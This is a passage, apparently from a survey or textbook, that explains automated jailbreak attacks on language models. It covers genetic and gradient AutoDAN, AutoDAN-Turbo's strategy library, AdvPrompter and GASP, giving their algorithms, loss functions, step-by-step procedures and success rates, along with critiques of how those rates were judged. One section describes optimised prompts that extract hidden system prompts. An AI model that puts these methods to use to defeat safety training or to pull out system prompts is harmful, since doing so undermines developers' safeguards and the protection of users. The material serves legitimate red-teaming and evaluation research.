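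The search and the scoring used similar lists of refusal phrases, so a reply that avoided them could end the search and count as a success. GCG had the same stopping rule in this experiment, so the comparison is at least fair. As a check, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each reply essentially answered the request. By this measure, the full method's success rate on Llama-2 rose to 65.6%, while GCG's fell to 43.1%. The rate could rise because some replies answer the request and then add that the activity is illegal, which the phrase list treats as a refusal.

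A more serious limit on the Llama-2 result is that the model ran without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. This was reasonable, since Meta's own guidance had recommended an empty system prompt from August 2023. But Liu and colleagues report that their algorithm does poorly when Llama-2 has a strong system prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of only 4% on Llama-2 with the genetic version, even when success was judged by matching refusal phrases.

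The prompts found on Llama-2 worked for 72.9% of requests on Vicuna and 73.1% on Guanaco, compared with 13.7% and 11.5% for GCG's suffixes. The unaltered DAN prototype already worked about a third of the time on both models, so not all of that success came from the search. Prompts found on Vicuna worked on Llama-2 only 6.4% of the time.

The most striking transfer was to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where prompts found on Llama-2 worked on 65.8% of requests and the unaltered prototype on 0.4%. However, the prototype was not representative of the jailbreaks people had written. The shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested on this version had an average success rate of 68.5%. They used different requests and a different judge, but the gap between 0.4% and 68.5% is large enough to suggest that the search had made a weak prompt about as effective as an ordinary one. On GPT-4, the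 transferred prompts worked on only 0.8% of requests.

A single prompt could also work for several requests. When Liu and colleagues tried the prompt they had found for one request on the next twenty, it worked 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama-2, compared with 31% and 13% for GCG's suffixes.

### How much the human prototype contributes

Liu and colleagues tested their method with parts removed, which gives a rough measure of how much the person who wrote the DAN prompt contributed. Each search in this table adds one part to the search above it. The GPT-3.5 column gives the success rate when the same prompts, developed on Llama-2, are used on GPT-3.5.

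| Version | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAN prototype, no search | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Genetic search from a plain instruction | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| Adding the DAN prototype | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| Adding rewriting by a language model | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| Adding the search over words | 60.8% | 65.8% |

The prototype prompt hardly worked by itself, but it added 14 percentage points to the success rate on Llama-2 and 15 on GPT-3.5. With neither the prototype nor a language model to do the rewriting, the genetic search's success rate on Llama-2 fell well below GCG's 45.4%.

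These figures may understate how much the method depends on human writing. The search without the DAN prototype still started from a human-written instruction of about the same length, which used the same role-play idea as DAN and told the model to act as an assistant that answers every question. No search in the experiment started from random text, so the 14 points measure only the advantage of a well-known jailbreak over an improvised one.

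Rewriting prompts with GPT-4 instead of replacing words with synonyms raised the success rate on Llama-2 by another 15 points, about as much as the DAN prototype did. GPT-4 mutates only about one prompt in a hundred, so much of its benefit may come from the variety it gives the first population. A smaller test on 100 requests also suggests this. Success on Llama-2 was 51% when GPT-4 wrote the first population and 33% when the program made it by swapping in synonyms from a dictionary. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-4's rewriting without the DAN prototype, so it is unclear whether a good rewriter could make up for a poor starting prompt.

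The search over words, which makes the algorithm "hierarchical", raised the success rate on Llama-2 by only 4.6 percentage points, or about 24 of 520 requests. A second run of a random search could easily change the total by several requests.

### Writing a suffix one token at a time

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues wanted an attack that needed no earlier jailbreak. They kept GCG's gradients and its affirmative opening but dropped its fixed string of 20 tokens. GCG can change any token at any time, and changing an early word in a sentence can turn everything after it into nonsense. The gradient AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does, and never changes a finished token.

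Let $c$ be the request and the part of the suffix already written, $v$ a candidate for the next token, and $t$ the affirmative opening that the attacker wants. A good $v$ should make $t$ likely and plausibly follow $c$. The program chooses the token in two steps.

The first step scores the whole vocabulary cheaply and keeps the 512 best tokens. The score is

$$w_1\, g_v + \log p(v \mid c),$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient's estimate of how much token $v$ would raise the log-probability of $t$. The second term is the target model's own prediction of the next token, so readability costs almost nothing to compute.

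Gradient estimates for text are unreliable, so the second step tries each of the 512 candidates in the target and computes the exact score

$$w_2 \log p(t \mid c, v) + \log p(v \mid c).$$

The program then draws a token at random, strongly favouring those with high scores. The gradient in the first step depends on the token currently in that position, so the program repeats both steps with the new token. When the top candidate repeats, usually after about four rounds, the program keeps the token and moves on to the next position.

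The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between jailbreaking and readability. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used 3 and 100. With $w_2 = 100$, a token that raises the log-probability of the opening by 0.01 gains one point, as much as a token gains by being 2.7 times as likely to come next.

A fixed weight works because language is more predictable in some places than in others. After "the", hundreds of nouns are about equally plausible, so a bonus of one point (the numbers here are invented) can decide between them. After "according", the word "to" might score at least six points higher than any other word, so the same bonus changes nothing. The attack therefore changes the wording only where several words are plausible, which keeps the sentence grammatical.

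Jain and colleagues had added a fluency term to GCG's loss but failed to get readable suffixes, and the two-step choice helps explain why. For comparison, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar version of GCG, which uses the fluency term only in the second step. By then the gradient has already picked the candidates, and hardly any of them are readable. In the researchers' own method, removing readability from the first step raised the suffixes' perplexity above 100, and removing the jailbreaking term from either step cut the success rate almost to zero.

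### Results and transfer of the gradient version

In the main experiment, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues searched for one suffix using either a single AdvBench request or 25 at once, then tested it on 25 other requests. Besides Vicuna and Guanaco, they attacked Pythia-12B, an open model that complied with 84% of the requests even without a suffix. The success rates below are for the test requests, and the perplexities are for suffixes from the 25-request searches.

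| Target | GCG, one request | Gradient AutoDAN, one request | GCG, 25 requests | Gradient AutoDAN, 25 requests | GCG, perplexity | Gradient AutoDAN, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 44.0% | 77.6% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 287,884 | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | 57.6% | 69.3% | 96.0% | 89.3% | 615,979 | 42 |
| Pythia-12B | 88.7% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 95.5% | 8,603 | 63 |

When the methods learned from 25 requests, GCG did better than the readable suffixes on all three models, by 4 to 9 points without a perplexity filter. When they learned from only one request, the readable suffixes transferred better to new requests on Vicuna and Guanaco. This is probably because GCG can use any string and so overfits to its single request, while readable text has fewer ways to overfit.

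A perplexity of 12 is far below the median of 126 for a collection of real user prompts. But Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with Vicuna-13B, a larger version of the Vicuna-7B model that helped choose the words, so the figure is probably lower than an unrelated model would give. Suffixes generated with Guanaco and Pythia had higher perplexity. The figures also can't be compared with those for the genetic version, which were measured with GPT-2.

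Although their perplexity is low, many of the published suffixes are strings of fluent phrases that don't form a coherent instruction, and some turn into what looks like a fragment of another conversation. Recognisable strategies still appear in them. Some move the request into a fictional world, a foreign language or computer code, and others add many detailed demands about format. People writing jailbreaks by hand had already found these strategies, but the search found them without any examples to copy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that unusual settings take the model outside what its safety training covered, and that detailed demands bring its training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse.

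Llama-2 was again hard to jailbreak. With the usual weights, a suffix found using a single request worked on 11.3% of new requests, about the same as GCG's 11.7%. Raising $w_2$ to 150 increased the success rate to 35.0% but also increased perplexity from 225 to 769. Results varied widely between runs. Suffixes found using several requests unexpectedly did worse on Llama-2 than those found using one, and the researchers suspected a fault in their code. They acknowledged that genetic methods could produce readable jailbreaks for Llama-2 at high rates and that their method could not yet.

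The transfer results look much stronger. The gradient AutoDAN's suffixes, generated on Vicuna-7B, worked on 66.1% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.4% of requests to GPT-4, both hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. GCG's suffixes, also generated on Vicuna alone, worked on 16.7% and 0%. Azure's filter on the models' replies made little difference, lowering the gradient AutoDAN's rates to 58.9% and 28.9%.

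Zhu, Zhang and colleagues judged these transfers by checking whether the reply began with a refusal phrase, but their own test of that method casts doubt on the GPT-4 figure. In a separate set of 200 GPT-4 replies, the check counted 23.5% as successes, while human readers counted 10.5%. GPT-4 often seemed to go along with a request and then steer it to something harmless. If the same error applies to the main experiment, the true rate on GPT-4 was closer to 13% than to 29%. On GPT-3.5 the check counted 73.0% and human readers 56.8%, a gap slightly wider in points but much smaller in proportion to the human count.

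This may also explain part of the contrast with the genetic version's 0.8% on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues searched the whole reply for refusal phrases, including words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so they would have rejected many replies that pass a check of the opening words. The two groups also used different GPT-4 services and optimised their prompts on different models, so we can't tell from these figures which method transfers better.

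The gradient AutoDAN has no built-in jailbreaking strategies, so it can be used for other goals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the affirmative opening with the first words of a secret system prompt, and searched for text that would make the model reveal it. The resulting prompts extracted 95.6% of unseen system prompts from Vicuna-7B and 77.8% from Vicuna-13B, while asking for the system prompt directly worked 2% of the time.

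### AutoDAN-Turbo and its library of strategies

PAIR's attacker starts every harmful request with the same instructions and no record of what worked on earlier ones. AutoDAN-Turbo adds a memory that carries over between requests. It needs only black-box access and uses four language models: an attacker, the target, a scorer that rates how harmful each reply is, and a summariser that turns successful changes into general advice.

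Liu, Li and colleagues define a strategy as any information that raises the score when the attacker adds it to a prompt. The method finds strategies by comparing its own attempts:

1. In a warm-up stage, the attacker makes up to 150 attempts at each of 50 requests, using any approach it can come up with. The program records every prompt, reply and score.
2. The program picks two attempts at random. If the second scored higher, the summariser compares the two prompts and writes a name and a short definition for whatever made the second one better.
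3. The program stores this strategy in the library with the improved prompt as an example. It files the entry under the target's reply to the weaker prompt.
4. On a new request, the attacker makes one attempt without help. The program then searches the library for replies similar to the one it has just received, and from those entries takes the strategies that had raised the score most.
5. The attacker writes its next prompt with these strategies in its instructions. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, and new improvements enter the library as the method goes along.

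The program files strategies by the target's reply. When the target refuses, the program looks up what overcame a similar refusal before, even if the earlier request was about something else. To find similar replies, it converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

The attacker's instructions depend on how well the retrieved strategies worked. If one of them raised the score by more than five points, the attacker must use it. If the best gains were between two and five points, the attacker may combine several strategies. If none reached two points, the attacker must avoid those strategies and try something new.

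One entry in the library combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users, a familiar technique in advertising. The method discovers such strategies "from scratch" only in the sense that nobody supplies a list. Both the attacker and the summariser were trained on huge amounts of human writing, which surely included a good deal about persuasion and perhaps some about jailbreaks.

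### AutoDAN-Turbo's results, and how it practised for them

After the warm-up, AutoDAN-Turbo made five passes through HarmBench's 400 text requests, adding to its library. Liu, Li and colleagues then froze the library and measured success on one more pass. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. The comparison includes Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that picks from eight human-defined strategies.

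| Target | PAIR | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.9% | 8.4% | 20.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 22.2% | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 21.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 43.0% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.6% | 35.8% | 51.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of all eight targets | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.1% | 57.7% |

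These results are with Llama-3-70B as the attacker. Gemma-7B, a much smaller model from Google, did almost as well, with an average of 56.4%. But with Gemma as the attacker, the method scored only 3.0% on Claude 2 and 1.6% on Claude 2.1, no better than several older attacks.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it tested AutoDAN-Turbo on the same 400 requests the method had practised on, so its library could already contain a prompt that had worked for the request being tested. Liu, Li and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations, but PAIR and TAP cannot carry anything over from one pass to the next.

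A second test partly addresses this objection. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets, so it can't have depended mainly on memorised prompts. But one of those datasets was AdvBench, which also supplied the 50 warm-up requests, so a few of the test requests may not have been new.

The library also worked for other models. Liu, Li and colleagues built a small library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B as both attacker and target, froze it, and gave it to other attackers. With Llama-3-70B as attacker and target, the success rate was 58.8%, close to the 67.2% in the main experiment. With Llama-2-7B attacking Llama-3-70B, it was only 41.3%. Letting the attackers add new strategies usually raised the rate by just a few points. The choice of attacker mattered more than adding strategies, as it had for PAIR.

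Success rates at different numbers of queries give some evidence that AutoDAN-Turbo's memory helps. With Llama-3-70B as the target and an average of ten queries per request, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.3% of requests and PAIR on 9.5%. At 25 queries the rates were 46.0% and 21.5%, and at 125 they were 63.8% and 21.5%. A method that learns should show this pattern. But PAIR's rate stays the same after 20 queries per request, although the same paper reports that PAIR's successes on this model took about 50 queries on average. These two results can hardly both be true of the same setup, so the size of AutoDAN-Turbo's advantage is uncertain.

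The replies were also less useful than the success rates imply. The StrongREJECT scheme grades each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25, and Rainbow Teaming came second with 0.13.

AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't need human ideas, but it benefits from them. Adding seven strategies from other research papers raised its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%, and on Llama-2-7B from 34.3% to 39.4%. These strategies helped more when added after the method had stopped finding new ones than when added at the start, probably because the attacker then had more strategies of its own to combine them with.

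### Searching the library harder

AutoDAN-Turbo writes one prompt per turn, using strategies it retrieves from a library. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) keeps the library but has the attacker try several prompts per turn. It uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as both attacker and scorer.

They tested two ways of doing this. In best-of-N, the attacker writes N prompts from the same strategies, sends them all to the target and keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, the program tries the most relevant strategies one at a time and keeps the best W. It then tries adding each possible further strategy to each of these, and again keeps the best W combinations.

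| Target | One prompt per turn | Best of 8 | Beam search, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, was much harder to jailbreak than the Llama models, and beam search helped most against it. Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies matters most against well-defended models.

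The number of prompts could also explain beam search's gains over best of 8. Best of 8 sends the target eight prompts per turn. Beam search with W = 8 draws on a pool of at least nine strategies, trying eight of them alone and then at least 64 pairs, so it sends at least 72 prompts per turn. It gained about two points on the Llama models and nearly eight on o4-mini, where best-of-N with 72 prompts might have done as well. As with PAIR's refinement, there is no comparison with equal numbers of queries.

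### What each version takes from people and from the target

| | Genetic AutoDAN | Gradient AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target during the search | Probability of a chosen reply | Weights and gradients | Text only |
| Starting point | A DAN prompt | An empty suffix | An empty library |
| What people write | The prototype, affirmative openings and a list of refusal phrases | Affirmative openings | Instructions for the attacker, scorer and summariser |
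| What a language model contributes | GPT-4 rewrites the prompts | The target predicts readable next words | Separate models write prompts, score replies and name strategies |
| Result | A long prompt to join to the request | A suffix | A complete prompt and a reusable library |

An attack that needs less human input needs more of other resources. The gradient-based AutoDAN uses the target's weights instead of a prototype. AutoDAN-Turbo needs neither, but it has to make thousands of attempts to fill its library, unless the attacker downloads one that somebody else has built.

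Because of these requirements, only AutoDAN-Turbo can attack a commercial model directly. The other two have to search for a prompt on an open model, and that prompt must then transfer to the commercial one. Transfer worked fairly well on GPT-3.5 and much less well on GPT-4.

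## How AdvPrompter trains a model to write adversarial suffixes

GCG and the two AutoDAN attacks of 2023 run a new search for every harmful request, unless the attacker accepts one fixed suffix for all of them. AdvPrompter (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) does its searching in advance, while training a language model on a few hundred harmful requests. The trained model can then write a suffix for a new request in a second or two. As in GCG, the suffix goes after the request, but it reads as English and usually refers to the topic.

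The general name for this is amortised optimisation, because the attacker does a large amount of computation once and reuses the result for every later prompt. In slides about the method, Paulus and colleagues list the drawbacks of running separate searches: each one is slow, they repeatedly solve much the same problem, and nothing learned in one search helps the next. AutoDAN-Turbo addresses the last drawback by keeping written advice in a library, while AdvPrompter keeps what it has learned in the attacker model's weights.

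### What the attacker model learns to minimise

Let $x$ be the harmful request, $q$ the suffix and $y$ the affirmative opening that the attacker wants. The best suffix for a single request is the one that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = \ell_\phi(y \mid [x,q]) + \lambda\,\ell_\eta(q \mid x).$$

The first term is the adversarial loss, which is low when the target model is likely to begin its reply with $y$:

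$$\ell_\phi(y \mid [x,q]) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{1}{t}\,\log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid [x,q,y_{<t}]\big).$$

Here $[x,q]$ is the request followed by the suffix, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the opening, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the opening, and $\phi$ is the target's fixed set of weights. This is GCG's loss with each token's term multiplied by $1/t$, so the first token counts ten times as much as the tenth. Paulus and colleagues chose this weighting because the first words of a reply strongly influence the rest.

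The second term is low when the suffix is fluent:

$$\ell_\eta(q \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log p_\eta\big(q_t \mid [x,q_{<t}]\big).$$

The weights $\eta$ belong to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no chat or safety training. The number $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters compared with jailbreaking.

AdvPrompter doesn't solve this problem separately for each request. It trains an attacker model with weights $\theta$, which reads $x$ and writes a suffix $q_\theta(x)$, to do well on average over a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of requests and their openings:

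$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big(x,\,q_\theta(x),\,y\big).$$

The attacker model starts as a copy of the base model, so its suffixes are fluent before training begins, though few of them work.

Paulus and colleagues give $\lambda$ as 100, or 150 for attacks on Llama-2's chat model. Puzzlingly, these values would make fluency far outweigh jailbreaking in the formula, especially on the hardest target. The gradient AutoDAN used the same two numbers as weights on its jailbreaking term, so AdvPrompter's code may multiply its own jailbreaking term by $\lambda$ instead.

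### Search, then imitate

The attacker model is difficult to train with gradient descent on $\theta$, the usual method, because a suffix consists of discrete tokens and so doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Changing an early token also alters the context for every later one. Paulus and colleagues compare this to moving a jointed robot arm into position when each joint has to keep reacting to the joints before it. Giving each joint its correct angle is much easier.

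Their training method therefore finds a good suffix first and then teaches the attacker model to write it:

1. For one request, the attacker model predicts the next token of the suffix, and the program samples 48 candidates from that prediction.
2. The program adds each candidate to the suffix so far and computes $\mathcal{L}$, using the target's probabilities for the affirmative opening and the base model's probabilities for the suffix.
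3. It keeps four partial suffixes, called beams, and extends each of them with 48 candidates. From the resulting 192 it draws the next four at random, with better odds for those with a lower loss.
4. It repeats this until the suffixes are 30 tokens long, and picks the one with the lowest loss.
5. It stores the request and its suffix in a replay buffer, a list of up to 256 of the best finds. Suffixes that jailbroke the target and have a low loss get priority.
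6. After every eight requests, it draws examples from the buffer and trains the attacker model to make those suffixes more likely.

Paulus and colleagues use several beams because taking the best token at each step often led to a poor suffix. A token that looks mediocre at one step may allow a much better continuation. The buffer lets the attacker model learn from a good suffix more than once and keeps the examples varied.

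The training in step 6 is ordinary next-token prediction. If $q$ is a suffix from the buffer, the attacker model minimises

$$\ell_\theta(q \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log p_\theta\big(q_t \mid [x,q_{<t}]\big).$$

During training, AdvPrompter predicts each token of a suffix from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. The program uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. This saves memory because the base model and the attacker model can share the original weights.

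The search and the attacker model improve together. At first the search found worse suffixes than the gradient AutoDAN, because the untrained attacker model proposed poor candidates. After more training, the search found suffixes that were as good or better. Training takes ten passes over 312 requests, or about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs for a 7B target model.

### Choosing one token

Suppose the program keeps two beams and samples three candidates, "for", "in" and "without", to extend one of them. The desired opening is "Sure here" and $\lambda$ is 0.5. All the numbers are invented. The suffix so far adds the same amount to all three losses, so the table omits that amount.

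| Candidate | Target's probability of "Sure" | Then of "here" | Adversarial loss | Base model's probability of the candidate | Fluency loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4.26 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4.86 |
| in | 0.10 | 0.6 | 2.56 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.71 |
| without | 0.12 | 0.6 | 2.38 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.68 |

For "in", the adversarial loss is $-\log 0.10 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.6 = 2.30 + 0.26 = 2.56$, and the total is $2.56 + 0.5 \times 2.30 = 3.71$. The word "without" is slightly better at jailbreaking, but it is such an unlikely next word that "in" has the lowest total.

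The program then draws the beams with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 0.6$, a single draw has a 74% chance of picking "in", 15% for "without" and 11% for "for". A lower temperature would favour "in" even more.

### Why it needs no gradients

AdvPrompter gets its shortlist of tokens from the attacker model, whereas the gradient-based AutoDAN needs the target's gradients to produce one. Training AdvPrompter therefore requires only grey-box access to the target, to obtain the probability of a chosen reply. Once trained, AdvPrompter can write prompts without access to the target. Attacking a commercial model still requires transfer, as it does for the genetic AutoDAN.

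Paulus and colleagues argue that gradients aren't very useful for this task, since text is discrete and the demand for readable text rules out most tokens. They tested part of this argument by giving the gradient AutoDAN the trained attacker model's shortlist in place of its own. AutoDAN then succeeded at least as often and ran about ten times faster. However, the attacker model had already learned from millions of evaluations of the target. The result therefore shows that training can replace gradients, but not that gradients are useless to an attacker without a trained model.

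Reinforcement learning also doesn't need the target's gradients, and Paulus and colleagues tried it as a baseline. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training chatbots on human preferences, with a reward that rose as the adversarial loss fell. PPO learned a suffix that jailbroke Vicuna-7B when trained on a single request, but on the full training set the loss fell only a little and the success rate didn't improve.

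The AdvPrompter paper gives two likely reasons for PPO's poor results: the model has about 32,000 tokens to choose from at every position, and very few suffixes work. PPO also received only one score for each finished suffix, which gave little indication of which words had helped, whereas AdvPrompter's search compares alternatives at every token. This was one baseline with one set of settings, so it is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

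### Results on AdvBench

Paulus and colleagues split AdvBench's 520 requests into 312 for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. Each cell below gives ASR@10 and then ASR@1 on the test requests, averaged over three training runs. GCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN each used universal suffixes, which stay the same for every request.

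| Target | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | GCG | Gradient AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% / 33.4% | 85.6% / 35.6% | 82.7% / 36.7% | 84.9% / 63.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% / 19.5% | 74.7% / 23.1% | 81.2% / 29.4% | 78.4% / 23.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.7% / 1.0% | 46.1% / 12.5% | 2.1% / 1.0% | 2.1% / 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% / 54.3% | 95.9% / 58.7% | 99.0% / 46.2% | 86.5% / 51.9% |
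| Falcon-7B | 98.1% / 78.8% | 98.3% / 79.1% | 90.2% / 58.5% | 90.3% / 60.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% / 80.3% | 100% / 84.6% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / 96.4% |

Paulus and colleagues think it is fair to compare AdvPrompter's ten attempts with a baseline's single attempt, because generating extra suffixes with AdvPrompter takes very little compute. With equal numbers of attempts, AdvPrompter has no general lead. When each method gets ten attempts, AdvPrompter beats both baselines on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2 and Falcon, loses to GCG on Vicuna-13B and Mistral, and ties on Pythia. With one attempt on Vicuna-7B, the gradient AutoDAN's fixed suffix works almost twice as often as AdvPrompter's tailored ones. Paulus and colleagues called their results state of the art in the 2024 paper and "highly competitive" in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues,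 2025).

AdvPrompter gains a lot from extra attempts because its suffixes vary. On Vicuna-7B, its success rate rises 54 points, from 33.4% with one attempt to about 87% with ten, compared with a rise of 22 points for the gradient-based AutoDAN. If each attempt had an independent 33.4% chance on every request, ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so some requests must be much harder than others. An untrained Llama-2 also did better with more attempts, which suggests that variety helps even without training.

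Predicting a suffix is also less reliable than searching for one. With a separate search for each training request, GCG jailbroke Vicuna-7B 99.1% of the time and the gradient AutoDAN 92.7%. On the same requests, AdvPrompter succeeded 56.7% of the time with one attempt and 93.3% with ten.

The Llama-2 results depend on the warm start. Paulus and colleagues first collected suffixes that worked well against Vicuna-13B and trained the attacker model on them for ten passes before starting the usual training against Llama-2. With the warm start, ASR@10 rose from 7.7% to 46.1%. An untrained attacker model probably finds so few suffixes that work on Llama-2 that the replay buffer contains few useful examples to train on.

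AdvPrompter's lead on Llama-2 is hard to interpret because the baselines did so badly. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for a universal GCG suffix on the same model, but in the AdvPrompter experiments GCG reached 2.1% with ten attempts. The two experiments must have differed in some important way, possibly in the system prompt or in how carefully the researchers tuned GCG. GCG run separately on each training request is a stronger baseline, and it broke Llama-2 on 23.7% of them. The warm-started AdvPrompter nearly matched that with one attempt, at 23.4%, and reached 48.4% with ten.

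*Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025), a paper by another group that introduces a competing attack called *JUMP*, also tested AdvPrompter. On one of the paper's two measures of success, AdvPrompter scored 82.7% on Vicuna-7B, 94.2% on Mistral and 7.7% on Llama-2 with ten attempts, all within five percentage points of the original results.

### Fluency costs more on a cautious target

On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with 76 for the gradient-based AutoDAN and over 91,000 for GCG. The average was 42 on Mistral and 87 on Llama-2, where the warm start that made the attack work raised it to 159. Paulus and colleagues measured perplexity with the same base model used to score fluency during training, so another model would probably give higher numbers.

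A perplexity of 159 is still far below the threshold a filter would use to catch GCG's suffixes. But it is 13 times the perplexity for Vicuna-7B, and the most successful suffixes for the most cautious model were also the least fluent. The gradient-based AutoDAN had the same problem with Llama-2.

Text with low perplexity doesn't always make sense. Many of the published suffixes break off mid-sentence because of the 30-token limit. Others specify a word count, assign points as in an exam, or, in one attack on GPT-4, list clock times. Most of these would be plausible fragments of a web page, which is the kind of text a base model learns to write.

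### Suffixes that change the request

AdvPrompter's suffixes sometimes change the meaning of a request, although Paulus and colleagues say they only disguise it. In one of the paper's examples, the suffix turns a question about how to bully people online into a request for bullying phrases to watch out for. The target model gives harmless advice, but the attack counts as a success because the response contains none of the listed refusal phrases.

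Di, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ProAdvPrompter* that AdvPrompter's suffixes often turn a harmful request into a harmless one. In their clearest example, the request asks for a tutorial on making a bomb and the suffix continues with "pop cake for my blog". Vicuna-7B responds with a recipe that uses vanilla cake mix and cherry pie filling.

This is predictable from the objective, which rewards an affirmative opening and a fluent suffix but has no term for keeping the request's meaning. Changing the subject makes it easy to get both the opening and the fluency. GCG restates the request in the desired opening to prevent this, but a reply about a bomb pop cake can begin with almost the same words as a reply about a bomb. The factor of $1/t$ probably makes the problem worse because it gives the least weight to the end of the restatement.

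Paulus and colleagues re-scored some of their results with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4 as the grader. On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's score fell from 87.5% to 72.8% with ten attempts and from 33.4% to 22.7% with one. The ranking of the methods stayed the same with ten attempts. With one attempt on Mistral, GCG moved from last place to first, with 41.4% against AdvPrompter's 35.1%, although Paulus and colleagues report that the ranking did not change.

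### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To test transfer, Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and used its suffixes on other models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On both OpenAI models, AdvPrompter did better than either baseline with one attempt, and its lead grew with ten. Llama-2 resisted all the methods.

AdvPrompter did worse than GCG on Vicuna-13B, the model it trained against, so a stronger attack on that model can't explain its advantage on the OpenAI models. Paulus and colleagues attribute the advantage to fitting each suffix to its request and to the variety among the ten suffixes. A universal suffix that exploits some quirk of Vicuna doesn't vary in this way.

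These results show transfer to fairly easy targets. Ordinary jailbreaks shared online had already worked about two-thirds of the time on the same version of GPT-3.5. Counting refusal phrases can also give badly misleading results on GPT-4, as the gradient AutoDAN's inventors found. Of the four GPT-4 replies that Paulus and colleagues print, one is a short story about a computer virus, one is a defamatory letter in verse that names nobody, and one mostly restates the request as a list. The fourth, a fake news article about a candidate called John Doe, is closest to what an attacker would want.

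### GASP: training without the target's probabilities

Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, kept AdvPrompter's alternation between search and training but removed the need for the target's probabilities. Their method trains directly against a model that returns only text:

1. An uncensored language model writes several suffixes for each AdvBench request, and a suffix model trains on them to get a reasonable start.
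2. For a given request, the suffix model writes a set of suffixes, and the program turns each one into a vector, so that similar suffixes have similar vectors.
3. The program tries some of the suffixes on the target, and a judge called GASPEval scores the replies by asking a language model 21 questions about their harmfulness.
4. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both a value and its uncertainty, predicts the scores of the suffixes that the program hasn't tried. The program next tries one that has either a promising prediction or a very uncertain one.
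5. When no untried suffix looks promising, the suffix model trains on the results, learning to prefer the most successful suffixes over the others.

Steps 3 and 4 only choose which existing suffixes to test. Basani and Zhang call this a search through a continuous space, but the program always converts a point in that space back to the nearest suffix it has already written. Choosing this way saves queries, but any new wording has to come from the suffix model.

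The GASP paper compared GASP with the warm-started AdvPrompter on 100 new requests that differed from the training data. The table shows how often each method succeeded within ten attempts, according to three judges.

| Target | Refusal phrases: AdvPrompter | Refusal phrases: GASP | StrongREJECT: AdvPrompter | StrongREJECT: GASP | GASPEval: AdvPrompter | GASPEval: GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
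| Mistral-7B | 52% | 58% | 71% | 84% | 77% | 82% |
| Falcon-7B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% | 13% | 31% | 17% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 1% | 8% | 34% | 5% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 0% | 4% | 31% | 7% | 64% |

GASP's success rate on Llama-3-8B is 1%, 34% or 71%, depending on the judge. The highest figure comes from GASPEval, which GASP used in training, so it may partly reflect suffixes tuned to that judge. GASP also leads under StrongREJECT, by 27 points on Llama-2-7B and 26 on Llama-3-8B, and this is better evidence of a real improvement because StrongREJECT was not used in training.

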